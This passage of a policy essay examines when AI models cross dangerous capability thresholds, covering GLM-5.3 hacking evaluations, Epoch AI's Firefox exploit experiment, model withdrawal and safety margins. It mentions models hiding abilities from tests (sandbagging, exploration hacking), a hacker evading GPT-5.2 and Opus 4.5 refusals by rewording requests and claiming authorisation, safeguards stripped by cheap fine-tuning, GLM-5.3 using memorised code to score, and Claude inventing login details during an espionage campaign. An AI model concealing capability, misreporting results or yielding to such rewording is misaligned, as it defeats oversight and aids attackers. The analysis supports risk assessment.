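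*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Fine-tuning can help if it removes the concealment, as it did with the password-locked models. But a model that recognises the purpose of the training could withhold its best answers, so reinforcement learning would never reward them. *Exploration Hacking* studies this possibility in a simulation of OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss.

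## Why the moment of crossing cannot be dated

Since a test before release cannot rule out a later crossing, developers and governments would like to know when one happens so that they can respond. The claim that nobody can date a crossing can mean either that the threshold is too vague for an exact moment to exist, or that the moment exists but nobody can observe it. A sharper definition can remove the vagueness, but it won't reveal what people are privately doing with a model.

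### Vague thresholds and the heap of sand

The standard illustration of vagueness is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ancient writers credited it to the fourth-century BC philosopher Eubulides of Miletus. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap surely leaves a heap. But if both statements are true, removing grains one at a time will eventually leave a single grain that is still a heap.

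The same reasoning applies to many capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help. Suppose an uplift study measures this help as the rise in novices' success rate on a safe substitute task. A rise of zero is not meaningful. If a given rise is not meaningful, then a rise a tenth of a percentage point larger is not meaningful either. Repeating this step 500 times implies that a rise of 50 points is not meaningful, which nobody would accept. The reasoning must fail at some step, but nobody can say which one.

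Philosophers disagree about how vague words work. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats a vague word as having many acceptable exact meanings. A statement containing the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable meanings of "meaningful help" range from a 5-point rise to a 20-point rise, and better scaffolds take a model past 5 points in March and past 20 in October. The statement that the model has crossed the threshold is then false in February, neither true nor false in June, and true in November. On this account, the crossing took place over about seven months and has no exact date.

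Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we cannot know where they lie. If he is right, a model starts to give "meaningful help" at one exact level, but we cannot know which. This makes little difference to a developer, who can replace the vague phrase with a number whether or not Williamson is right.

### Private scaffolds and unreported use

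Even with a numerical threshold, no one can tell when a model's effective capability crosses it without knowing every method anyone has for getting more out of the model, including secret ones. Companies that sell agents have commercial reasons to keep their best scaffolds private, and criminals have stronger reasons to hide theirs.

Results can stay hidden too. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer has no record of how they use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminal and state-linked groups could use such private agents to automate much of the work of breaking into networks. Unreported use can also be harmless. A security team might get an old model to find serious flaws in its employer's software, then fix them and tell nobody, without comparing the result with another company's threshold.

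*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that without advance tracking and evaluation, people may learn that open-weight models have crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused them.

### How the date depends on the definition

An exact threshold must specify at least the task, the success rate, the budget and the skill of the user. The choice of task alone can change whether a model has crossed it. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3, which scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). If the threshold is Mythos 5's level, GLM-5.3 had crossed it for finding flaws by the day of its launch but was still well short of it for exploiting them.

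The time a model is given can also determine whether it has crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's model card reports ExploitGym scores of 12% in two hours and 15% in six. If the threshold is 14%, the model has crossed it for someone who can wait six hours but not for someone who has only two.

The success rate at which a model counts as dangerous depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can retry in private needs a much lower rate than one whose first failure would raise an alarm. A model may reach 1% many months before it reaches 90%, and it may never reach 90%. The date also depends on the user's skill, because an expert can notice and correct an agent's mistakes, while a novice may have to wait until someone packages the whole method in a program that needs no supervision.

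Three options for each of the four choices give 81 exact thresholds, and each could have its own date. The dates follow some order, because a model cannot succeed 90% of the time before it succeeds 10% of the time, and $1,000 can buy whatever $100 can. The most permissive definition therefore gives the earliest date, and the most demanding gives the latest. If a model already meets the most demanding definition, it has crossed the threshold by any reasonable standard.

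### Three dates for one crossing

Once the threshold is exact, a crossing still has three dates that people easily confuse:

- the day it became possible, when a method that reaches the threshold first existed within the budget
- the day someone first achieved it
- the day it became known to others

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A model crosses the threshold if it can break into a standard practice network in at least three of ten runs, for no more than $500 a run, with a novice operating it.

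| Date | What happens | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer publishes the weights after a test in which the model succeeded once in 20 runs | Below the threshold |
| 10 April | A student publishes a memory tool for office agents. With it, the model would succeed in four of ten runs, at $700 each | Good enough, but too expensive |
| 20 June | Chip rental prices fall, and the same run costs $480 | Above the threshold, though nobody has tried |
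| 4 September | A gang with no hacking experience combines the model with the memory tool and succeeds | Above, and the gang knows |
| 15 January | Investigators recover the gang's files, identify the model and publish their findings | Above, and everyone knows |

The crossing became possible on 20 June, 11 weeks before anyone achieved it and almost seven months before the public heard of it. The only event that day was a price cut. The student had no interest in hacking, and the company that cut its prices had probably never heard of the memory tool. If the developer had repeated its March test on 1 July with the March scaffold, it would again have recorded about one success in 20 and concluded that nothing had changed.

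For a fixed threshold and budget, the dates always come in the same order:

possible ≤ achieved ≤ known

After January, researchers could try to work out the earliest of these dates by running the old weights with each tool that was public at the time, at the prices of the day. They would arrive at 20 June. If they later discovered that a forgotten tool from May had done the same job for $450, the date would move back to May. It could never move later, because one working recipe proves that the crossing was already possible. A documented success therefore gives the latest date on which a crossing can have become possible, just as a test score gives the lowest value that effective capability can have.

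### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. It had noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. The attackers, whom Anthropic judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had manipulated the publicly available Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

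Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The scaffold the group had built relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details, and Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic learned of this ability by seeing it used. The public learned of it about two months after Anthropic's first suspicions, and the group itself must have known earlier. Nobody has established when the campaign first became possible. The tools were already available, so the date depends on which version of Claude could first use them well enough. The case also does not prove that Claude had passed a particular capability threshold, because the campaign was not a standard test.

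Anthropic could discover the campaign only because the model ran on its servers. With a downloaded model, the evidence has to come from the victim. In August 2026, as Axios reported, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Investigators of such attacks have to work from the traces the attackers left, which may not identify the model.

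### GLM-5.3 after its release

GLM-5.3 is a good test case because several organisations examined it soon after its release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access during the two weeks before it released the weights. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. KIberblick confirms that the weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August. Unsloth, a separate developer, posted compressed copies the same day, so outsiders had the model by then.

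Five outside assessments appeared in the following nine weeks. The last came from Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government-backed technology agency, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

| Published in 2026 | Tester | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI | Hacking ability compared with other models | The most capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind leading US systems |
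| 29 September | Anthropic | Building working attacks on software flaws | Success in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Late October | Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks | Completed three at least once |
| 29 October | Epoch AI | Attacks on current versions of Firefox and Chrome | Succeeded against all six Firefox versions and failed against Chrome |
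| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Developing attack code | More than twice the ability of GLM-5.2 |

The Japanese result agrees with Z.ai's claim that exploitation scores had more than doubled. CAISI and Irregular both ranked GLM-5.3 above every open-weight model they had tested before. The evaluations differ on how close it came to the best closed models.

Anthropic's figures put GLM-5.3 almost level with the restricted Mythos Preview. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain a gap of six. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, so its refusals would have delayed few attackers.

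Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag than CAISI's four months, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from several hacking benchmarks. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before was January or February, when no such model was public. By CAISI's estimate, then, GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict a model, but by Epoch AI's it had not.

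A single tester's results can vary just as widely. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI said it had not tuned its set-up for the open models and might have slightly underestimated them.

GLM-5.3 was further behind in Irregular's attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment. Irregular credited GLM-5.3 with three scenarios, counting each as completed if the model succeeded once. The count might have been lower if Irregular had required success in most runs.

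A test can also make a crossing seem to come too early. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed, but that would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. A model may therefore score well on planted flaws before it can find the real ones an attacker needs. The three completed attack scenarios came from a different test.

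### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before the corrected version reaches users. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that interval to build a working attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough for the attack to read a file on the visitor's computer and send it away. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

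Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on model use for the Firefox work, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. This included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Once everything was in place, a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version. The two costs per version give different dates for the crossing. An attacker with $5,000 could not have paid for the development, but could have paid for about five successful attacks with the finished set-up. For that attacker, the crossing depends on when someone else builds and shares such a set-up.

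The skill an attacker would need is harder to judge. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model was given a few simple tools and an initial instruction, then worked without further help. But experienced researchers had built the environment and decided what to try, and a novice might have given up long before spending $100,000.

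Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, but they failed. Ament and colleagues do not treat these failures as strong evidence that Chrome is out of reach, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. GLM-5.3 would count as having crossed a threshold of "can compromise a major browser" but not one of "can compromise the most widely used browser".

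The experiment also allows an unusually precise estimate of when one crossing became possible. For each version, the model could use only information that was public when that version came out. Its success against the version of 17 September indicates that the attack was possible on that day, six weeks before Epoch AI published its report. Outsiders had been able to download the weights since 28 August, so someone with Epoch AI's money and skill who needed their own copy could first have carried out the attack at some point between then and 17 September.

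This estimate assumes that a capable attacker would have thought of a similar set-up in September. That is plausible because the tools were simple, though the cost of Epoch AI's experiments suggests that finding a working version took some effort. Epoch AI could work out the date only afterwards.

The same crossing may also have been temporary. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make such attacks harder. If the threshold is the ability to attack the current version of Firefox, a model can cross it in September and fall back below it at the end of October without any change in its weights. It could then cross again with a better method.

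None of these assessments proves that GLM-5.3 became more capable after its release. Irregular, for instance, tested the weights as Z.ai had published them. The results changed from September to October because the testers set different tasks and spent different amounts on them. Until someone repeats the same task with later methods on the same budget, the simplest explanation is that GLM-5.3 could already do most of this on 28 August and people took two months to find out.

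The date of the first criminal use of GLM-5.3, if there has been one, is unknown. Blog Donweb cites Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is some evidence against widespread use in attacks, but its strength depends on how often investigators can identify the model. If they identified it in one successful attack out of ten, ten such attacks would have a 35% chance of all going unattributed.

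### Setting a date by convention

People could still agree on a date. The law treats someone as an adult from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight, and the rule works well. A regulator could likewise decide that a model crosses a threshold on the day someone first publishes a documented success. Each model would then have at most one crossing date, which anyone could look up and companies could use in contracts and deadlines.

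Such a rule would settle the vagueness if it also specified the task, success rate, budget and skill. Otherwise, people would still argue about which success was the first. In August 2025, three months before its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Whether the first documented success dates from August or November 2025 depends on how much of the work the AI has to do by itself.

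The rule would not reveal hidden facts, however. A birthday works as a legal boundary because the authorities record every birth, but a success is documented only if someone attempts it, succeeds and publishes. Under the rule, GLM-5.3 became able to attack Firefox on 29 October, although Epoch AI's results indicate that it could have done so on 17 September. If Epoch AI had spent the money on something else, there would be no date. The rule would also give developers a reason to avoid thorough testing or to keep the results quiet.

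Economists date recessions afterwards. In December 2008, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research announced that the United States had entered a recession in December 2007. It could do this because government agencies had collected monthly figures on jobs, incomes and production. Testers could date a model's crossing in much the same way, usually to within a month, if they kept its weights and ran the same tests on them each month with the best public methods. They would not detect a crossing that came earlier through private methods. The delay also matters more than it does for recessions, because a developer needs stronger safeguards in place before the crossing.

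## Which models can be withdrawn and how much that matters

When people learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold, their options depend on who holds the weights. The provider of a hosted model can respond in several ways, but few of these still work once the weights are public.

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The provider switches the model off for everyone | The developer stops offering downloads, but existing copies still run |
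| Restrict | The provider checks who its customers are and limits what each can use | The licence forbids certain uses, but the developer doesn't know who has a copy |
| Monitor | The provider scans requests for misuse and bans accounts | Nobody sees what happens on private computers |
| Repair | The provider changes the model or its safeguards for all users at once | The developer publishes a better version, which people can ignore |

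According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the options it had while hosting the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can become much harder to get if services stop offering it. This would deter a casual user more than an organised attacker, who would probably have kept a copy.

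The services would also have to find versions derived from the model. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly modified existing ones. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### OpenAI's reversed update and gpt-oss

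In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users did not have to do anything to get it.

That August OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model. By the time Casper and colleagues compared the two cases, people were downloading the larger version from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a serious fault, the downloaded copies would have stayed in use. This made it more important to look for the worst case before release, as OpenAI did when it trained a copy to be dangerous.

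The GPT-4o update was easier to deal with than a model that crosses a danger threshold after release would be. The update introduced the fault, so the previous version did not have it. When a better scaffold takes a hosted model past a threshold, the weights have not changed since release, and there may be no safer version to return to. The provider then has to add filters, restrict access or replace the model with a weaker one, all of which make the service worse for ordinary customers.

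### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US export-control order against two Anthropic models is the clearest example so far of a government forcing a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The White House then put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that applied to all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the controls too complicated to apply customer by customer, so it shut both models down entirely. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

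Anthropic ended access to the models on the day of the order, and users had no copies they could keep running. An open-weight model could not have been withdrawn this way. But the withdrawal was indiscriminate. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was available only to companies that Anthropic had vetted, according to Masnick and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt. The vetted companies lost access along with everyone else.

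The order against two models did little about the demonstration that had prompted it, because many other models could produce the same one. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive quotes a test in which every other model tried could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, a stronger competitor, one day after the US restriction, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and its weights were public by 16 June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that a week later the administration was still debating how to let the Anthropic models back, while people in Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2 for matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agent work. But it was not a full substitute for the withdrawn models. CAISI found it less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8,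 which was already on general release, so the withdrawal did keep some hacking ability unavailable for those 19 days.

The Stimson Center raises a different concern, that a government could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. If a provider can withdraw a model, others can force it to do so, for good or bad reasons.

### How control over a hosted model can fail

A provider controls a hosted model only as long as nobody else has the weights. Anyone who steals them can do whatever the user of an open-weight model can. Fewer people have the stolen copy, at least until someone posts it online, as happened to Meta's LLaMA within a week. But the provider may not know about the theft, and would then still assume that it could recall the model.

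A model can also be withdrawn too late to prevent harm. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Security researchers at OALABS learned of this when they received a copy of his working files from a server he was using for attacks.

He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, stressed that he had permission and carried on. Uren's explanation is that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same if you don't know the user's intent. Both providers could have banned him at any time, but only if they had noticed him.

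Customers can sometimes retrain a hosted model as well. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. The same attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Gomes concludes that limits on open weights address one route to this problem but not the more fundamental weakness.

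The argument is right that hosting alone does not prevent harmful fine-tuning, but it is less convincing as a case for treating the two kinds of release alike. A provider that sells fine-tuning decides which training methods to offer, receives the training data and keeps the modified weights on its own servers. It can also delete those weights or close the service. Ten examples can remove a model's refusals, but adding skill on the scale of Z.ai's work on GLM-5.2 would require far more freedom than such a service normally gives its customers.

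### When a recall would have helped

Being unable to withdraw a model does damage only for as long as withdrawal would have kept the ability from attackers. Suppose a new scaffold takes an open-weight model past a threshold on 1 October, and on 1 March another developer publishes an open model that passes it without any help. If the first model had been hosted and its provider had withdrawn it on 1 November, attackers would have gone without the ability for four months. If the provider had taken until 1 February, they would have gone without it for one month, and after 1 March withdrawal would have made no difference.

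The lost protection is therefore

date when another open model passes − date when the provider would have acted

or zero if the other model comes first. Sceptics can argue that this period is usually short or non-existent, that not much harm happens during it, or that defenders benefit from the same ability at the same time.

### Whether newer models get there first

If a newer open-weight model passes the threshold before anyone has improved the old one enough, attackers will use the newer one, and it will hardly matter whether the old one passes it later. Uren goes further and thinks no one can keep dangerous models from criminals, so he wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk.

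Several organisations have measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. AISI gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed since AISI's earlier internal tests of models from January to September 2025, which found a lag of six to ten months.

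Barry's later figure of six to seven months comes from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind it in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. The figure counts from the GPT releases in March and April to October, when Epoch AI published the comparison. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag between releases was only about four to five months, close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

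For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind in December.

| Source | Ability | Published | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
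| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The best open models also need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year, so an attacker with only a good home computer has to wait longer than one who can rent a server.

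Even so, the sceptics have a strong case in hacking because of the lags. GPT-5.4 scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in March. The highest score by a closed model was at least 162 in April and 171 in October, a rise of about two points a month since GPT-5.4. If open models improve at the same pace, an old one would have to gain two points a month from better prompts, scaffolds and training to keep level with new releases. The evidence on scaffolds suggests that most of the gain comes from the first competent one, so few old models are likely to keep up for long.

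Further training blurs the comparison, because the newer model may be the old one trained further. GLM-5.3 overtook GLM-5.2 within two months and has the same base model. A sceptic can count it as a new model that made the old one irrelevant, but it equally shows how dangerous someone with enough money could make weights that were already public.

The lags also don't cover biology. Casper and colleagues report that some developers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering their training data, though the method did not work for gpt-oss. If filtering becomes common and effective, new open models could be worse at dangerous biology than old ones. An old model with better tools might then be the first to cross a biological capability threshold, with no newer open model to replace it.

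The old model also has to be compared with other open models. It can still add danger by passing the threshold after a hosted model has, because the hosted model's provider can watch for misuse and respond. Saxe argues for this reason that attackers' private use of open models deserves more attention than their access to restricted frontier models. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before everyone has the same ability without safeguards. If an improved old model passes the threshold two months before the next open release would have, defenders lose two of perhaps four to seven months.

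They may also lose those months without knowing it. New releases attract testers (GLM-5.3 had five outside assessments in nine weeks), but an old model usually has only the score from its launch. Anyone who relies on that score will plan for a weaker model than the one in circulation.

Finally, the argument assumes that new open models will keep coming. That is a reasonable prediction but a poor justification for any particular release, since every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the next one. If developers or governments decided to hold back stronger open models, the old ones would be the only dangerous ones in circulation, and nobody could withdraw them.

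### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

A model can cross a capability threshold without serious harm following. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects made this point on 6 October 2026 about GLM-5.3, which he considered the open model that had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some people predicted disaster if criminals ever got such a model. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed.

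He concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing problems to speed up, with no sudden jump in risk. He also welcomed the chance to test a prediction after years of debate about open models.

Other sceptics point to earlier warnings. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, says that people have predicted a cyber catastrophe for thirty years, and that news media treat the worry of important people as evidence of the threat. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet OpenAI launched it. Past false alarms give good reason to distrust a confident date for a catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence about models that can build attacks by themselves, which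 are new. GPT-5.5 is also a hosted model, so its launch did not test what happens when nobody can monitor the users.

Lambert soon became less sure. In late October software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the code platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". By 25 October he and Florian Brand were asking whether they had been wrong, in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He admitted that he was not a security expert and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software.

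Lambert wrote that the disruption had so far been confined to those running large digital products, though that could change. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one of several steps needed to cause harm. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, worked only if a victim opened a web page that the attacker had prepared. Lambert thought an attacker could get a victim to do this, possibly with serious consequences.

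Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic take the opposing view that GLM-5.3, whose safeguards are easy to bypass, significantly increases what malicious actors can do. They also defend restricting Mythos Preview, which trusted organisations used to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the head start can be checked from the dates.

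Those dates are a problem for Lambert's claim about April. The weights of GLM-5.3 became public on 28 August, nearly five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A quiet September shows at most that the world could cope with such a model for a few weeks after five months of preparation, not that it could have done so unprepared in April.

The disclosures in October are weak evidence about what the release of GLM-5.3 did. Lambert does not trace them to the model, and a disclosed flaw is often one that a defender has found and can now fix. The quiet in September is also weak evidence, because attackers may have used GLM-5.3 that month without anyone identifying the model.

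Even if Lambert is right that the yearly danger from one such model is small, it can add up when the model can't be withdrawn. If a model has a 5% chance each year of enabling a serious attack, the chance over five years is about 23%. If a provider could withdraw it after one year, the total would stay at 5%. If improving defences halve the yearly chance each year, the five-year figure is only about 9%. In this example, most of the added risk from being unable to withdraw the model depends on how quickly defences improve.

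### What defenders gain

Defenders can openly use the same models, tools and scaffolds as attackers. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them.

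Open weights let a hospital or a bank do this work on its own machines, without sending its code to anyone. AISI also lists as a benefit that a provider cannot change or discontinue an open model. The same permanence makes a recall impossible. A vetted company that relied on Mythos 5 for its defences lost access on 12 June, but the order did not affect companies that relied on an open model.

*When guardrails go wrong* cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, as a clear example of open models making defence easier. One incident can show that open models are useful to defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

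Whether they do depends largely on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* observes that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws, but repairs have not kept up. A maintainer has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone hasn't patched. If maintainers repaired 95% of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger, about 120 would remain.

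A fix can help attackers, as Ament and colleagues showed using Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Defenders with the same model could have found the same flaws, but they could not have protected users before the update arrived. Faster updates would give attackers less time to exploit such flaws with any model, including old ones that nobody can withdraw.

The balance also depends on who the defenders are. A large company can use a new model to scan its software every week and install fixes the same day. A small firm running a program that its maker no longer supports may never do either, even if the tools are free. The gains for well-equipped defenders do not cancel the losses of those who cannot use the tools.

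Defenders probably gain most in cybersecurity. Software makers can release a fix within days, and each fix protects against attackers whatever model they use. In biology, a new vaccine or drug usually takes much longer to develop and distribute. An open model that helped people make biological weapons would therefore remain dangerous for longer, and being unable to withdraw it would matter more.

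## Safety margins, repeated tests and weights that resist modification

A developer may be unable to withdraw a model, or may not notice when it becomes dangerous, but can allow for later gains in capability when deciding what to release. METR recommends a safety margin, which means acting while the model's score is still some distance below the capability threshold. The margin has to cover improvements the developer's own staff may make before the next round of tests, and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the weights.

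### How wide the margin has to be

Let T be the capability threshold and s the model's score in a test. The score may be too low by some amount E, through chance or because the testers missed a better method. After t months, new methods will have added a further gain, G(t). The model stays below the threshold as long as

s + E + G(t) < T

so the margin, T − s, has to be larger than E + G(t).

A developer that tests a hosted model every six months doesn't need to allow for gains that come in the second year, because later tests will capture them. But a new result protects people only once the developer has acted on it, so the period t includes the time between tests and the time needed to run the next test, decide what to do and put new safeguards in place.

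Here is an invented example. The threshold is 60 points out of 100. Chance could hide 3 points, and an outside team got 5 points more from the developer's previous model than its own testers did, so E is 8. The developer expects later methods to add 20 points in total, with half of the remaining gain arriving each year:

G(t) = 20 × (1 − 2^(−t/12))

Running a test and deciding takes a month, and new safeguards take another.

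| How the developer releases and tests the model | Months before it can act | Expected gain | Margin needed | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, tests every 3 months | 5 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 47.0 |
| Hosted, tests every 6 months | 8 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 44.6 |
| Hosted, tests every 12 months | 14 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 40.9 |
| Open weights | No limit | 20.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 |

A developer can keep testing an open-weight model after release, but it cannot recall the copies, whatever the tests show. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover every gain that anyone will ever make with those weights. A model that scored 40 would be acceptable if the developer hosted it and tested it every six months, but not if the developer released the weights. The hosted model would also stop being acceptable if someone stole its weights.

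The open-weight row can give a margin only because the gains in the example level off. If they continued at one point a month, even a model that scored zero would reach the threshold after 52 months, so no margin would be wide enough to last indefinitely. The developer could then cover only a limited period, such as the time until it expected other open models to pass the threshold anyway.

A single forecast also leaves out a lot of risk. If 7.4 points is the average gain over eight months, the true gain will often be larger, so a cautious developer would use a high estimate. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 added 30 points on ExploitBench in two months, which would have used up every margin in the table. But with a wide margin, the developer in the example would have to hold back every open model that scored between 32 and 60, including some that nobody would ever have improved enough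 to be dangerous.

### Anthropic's rule and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing again after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were also supposed to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute.

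For a model whose training had ended, the whole buffer was available for later gains. The buffer could have absorbed a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the low end of the typical range that Davidson and colleagues estimated, but not a gain of 10. If the company was still training the model and effective compute rose fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 remained for other gains.

Anthropic (2026) describes on its policy page where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

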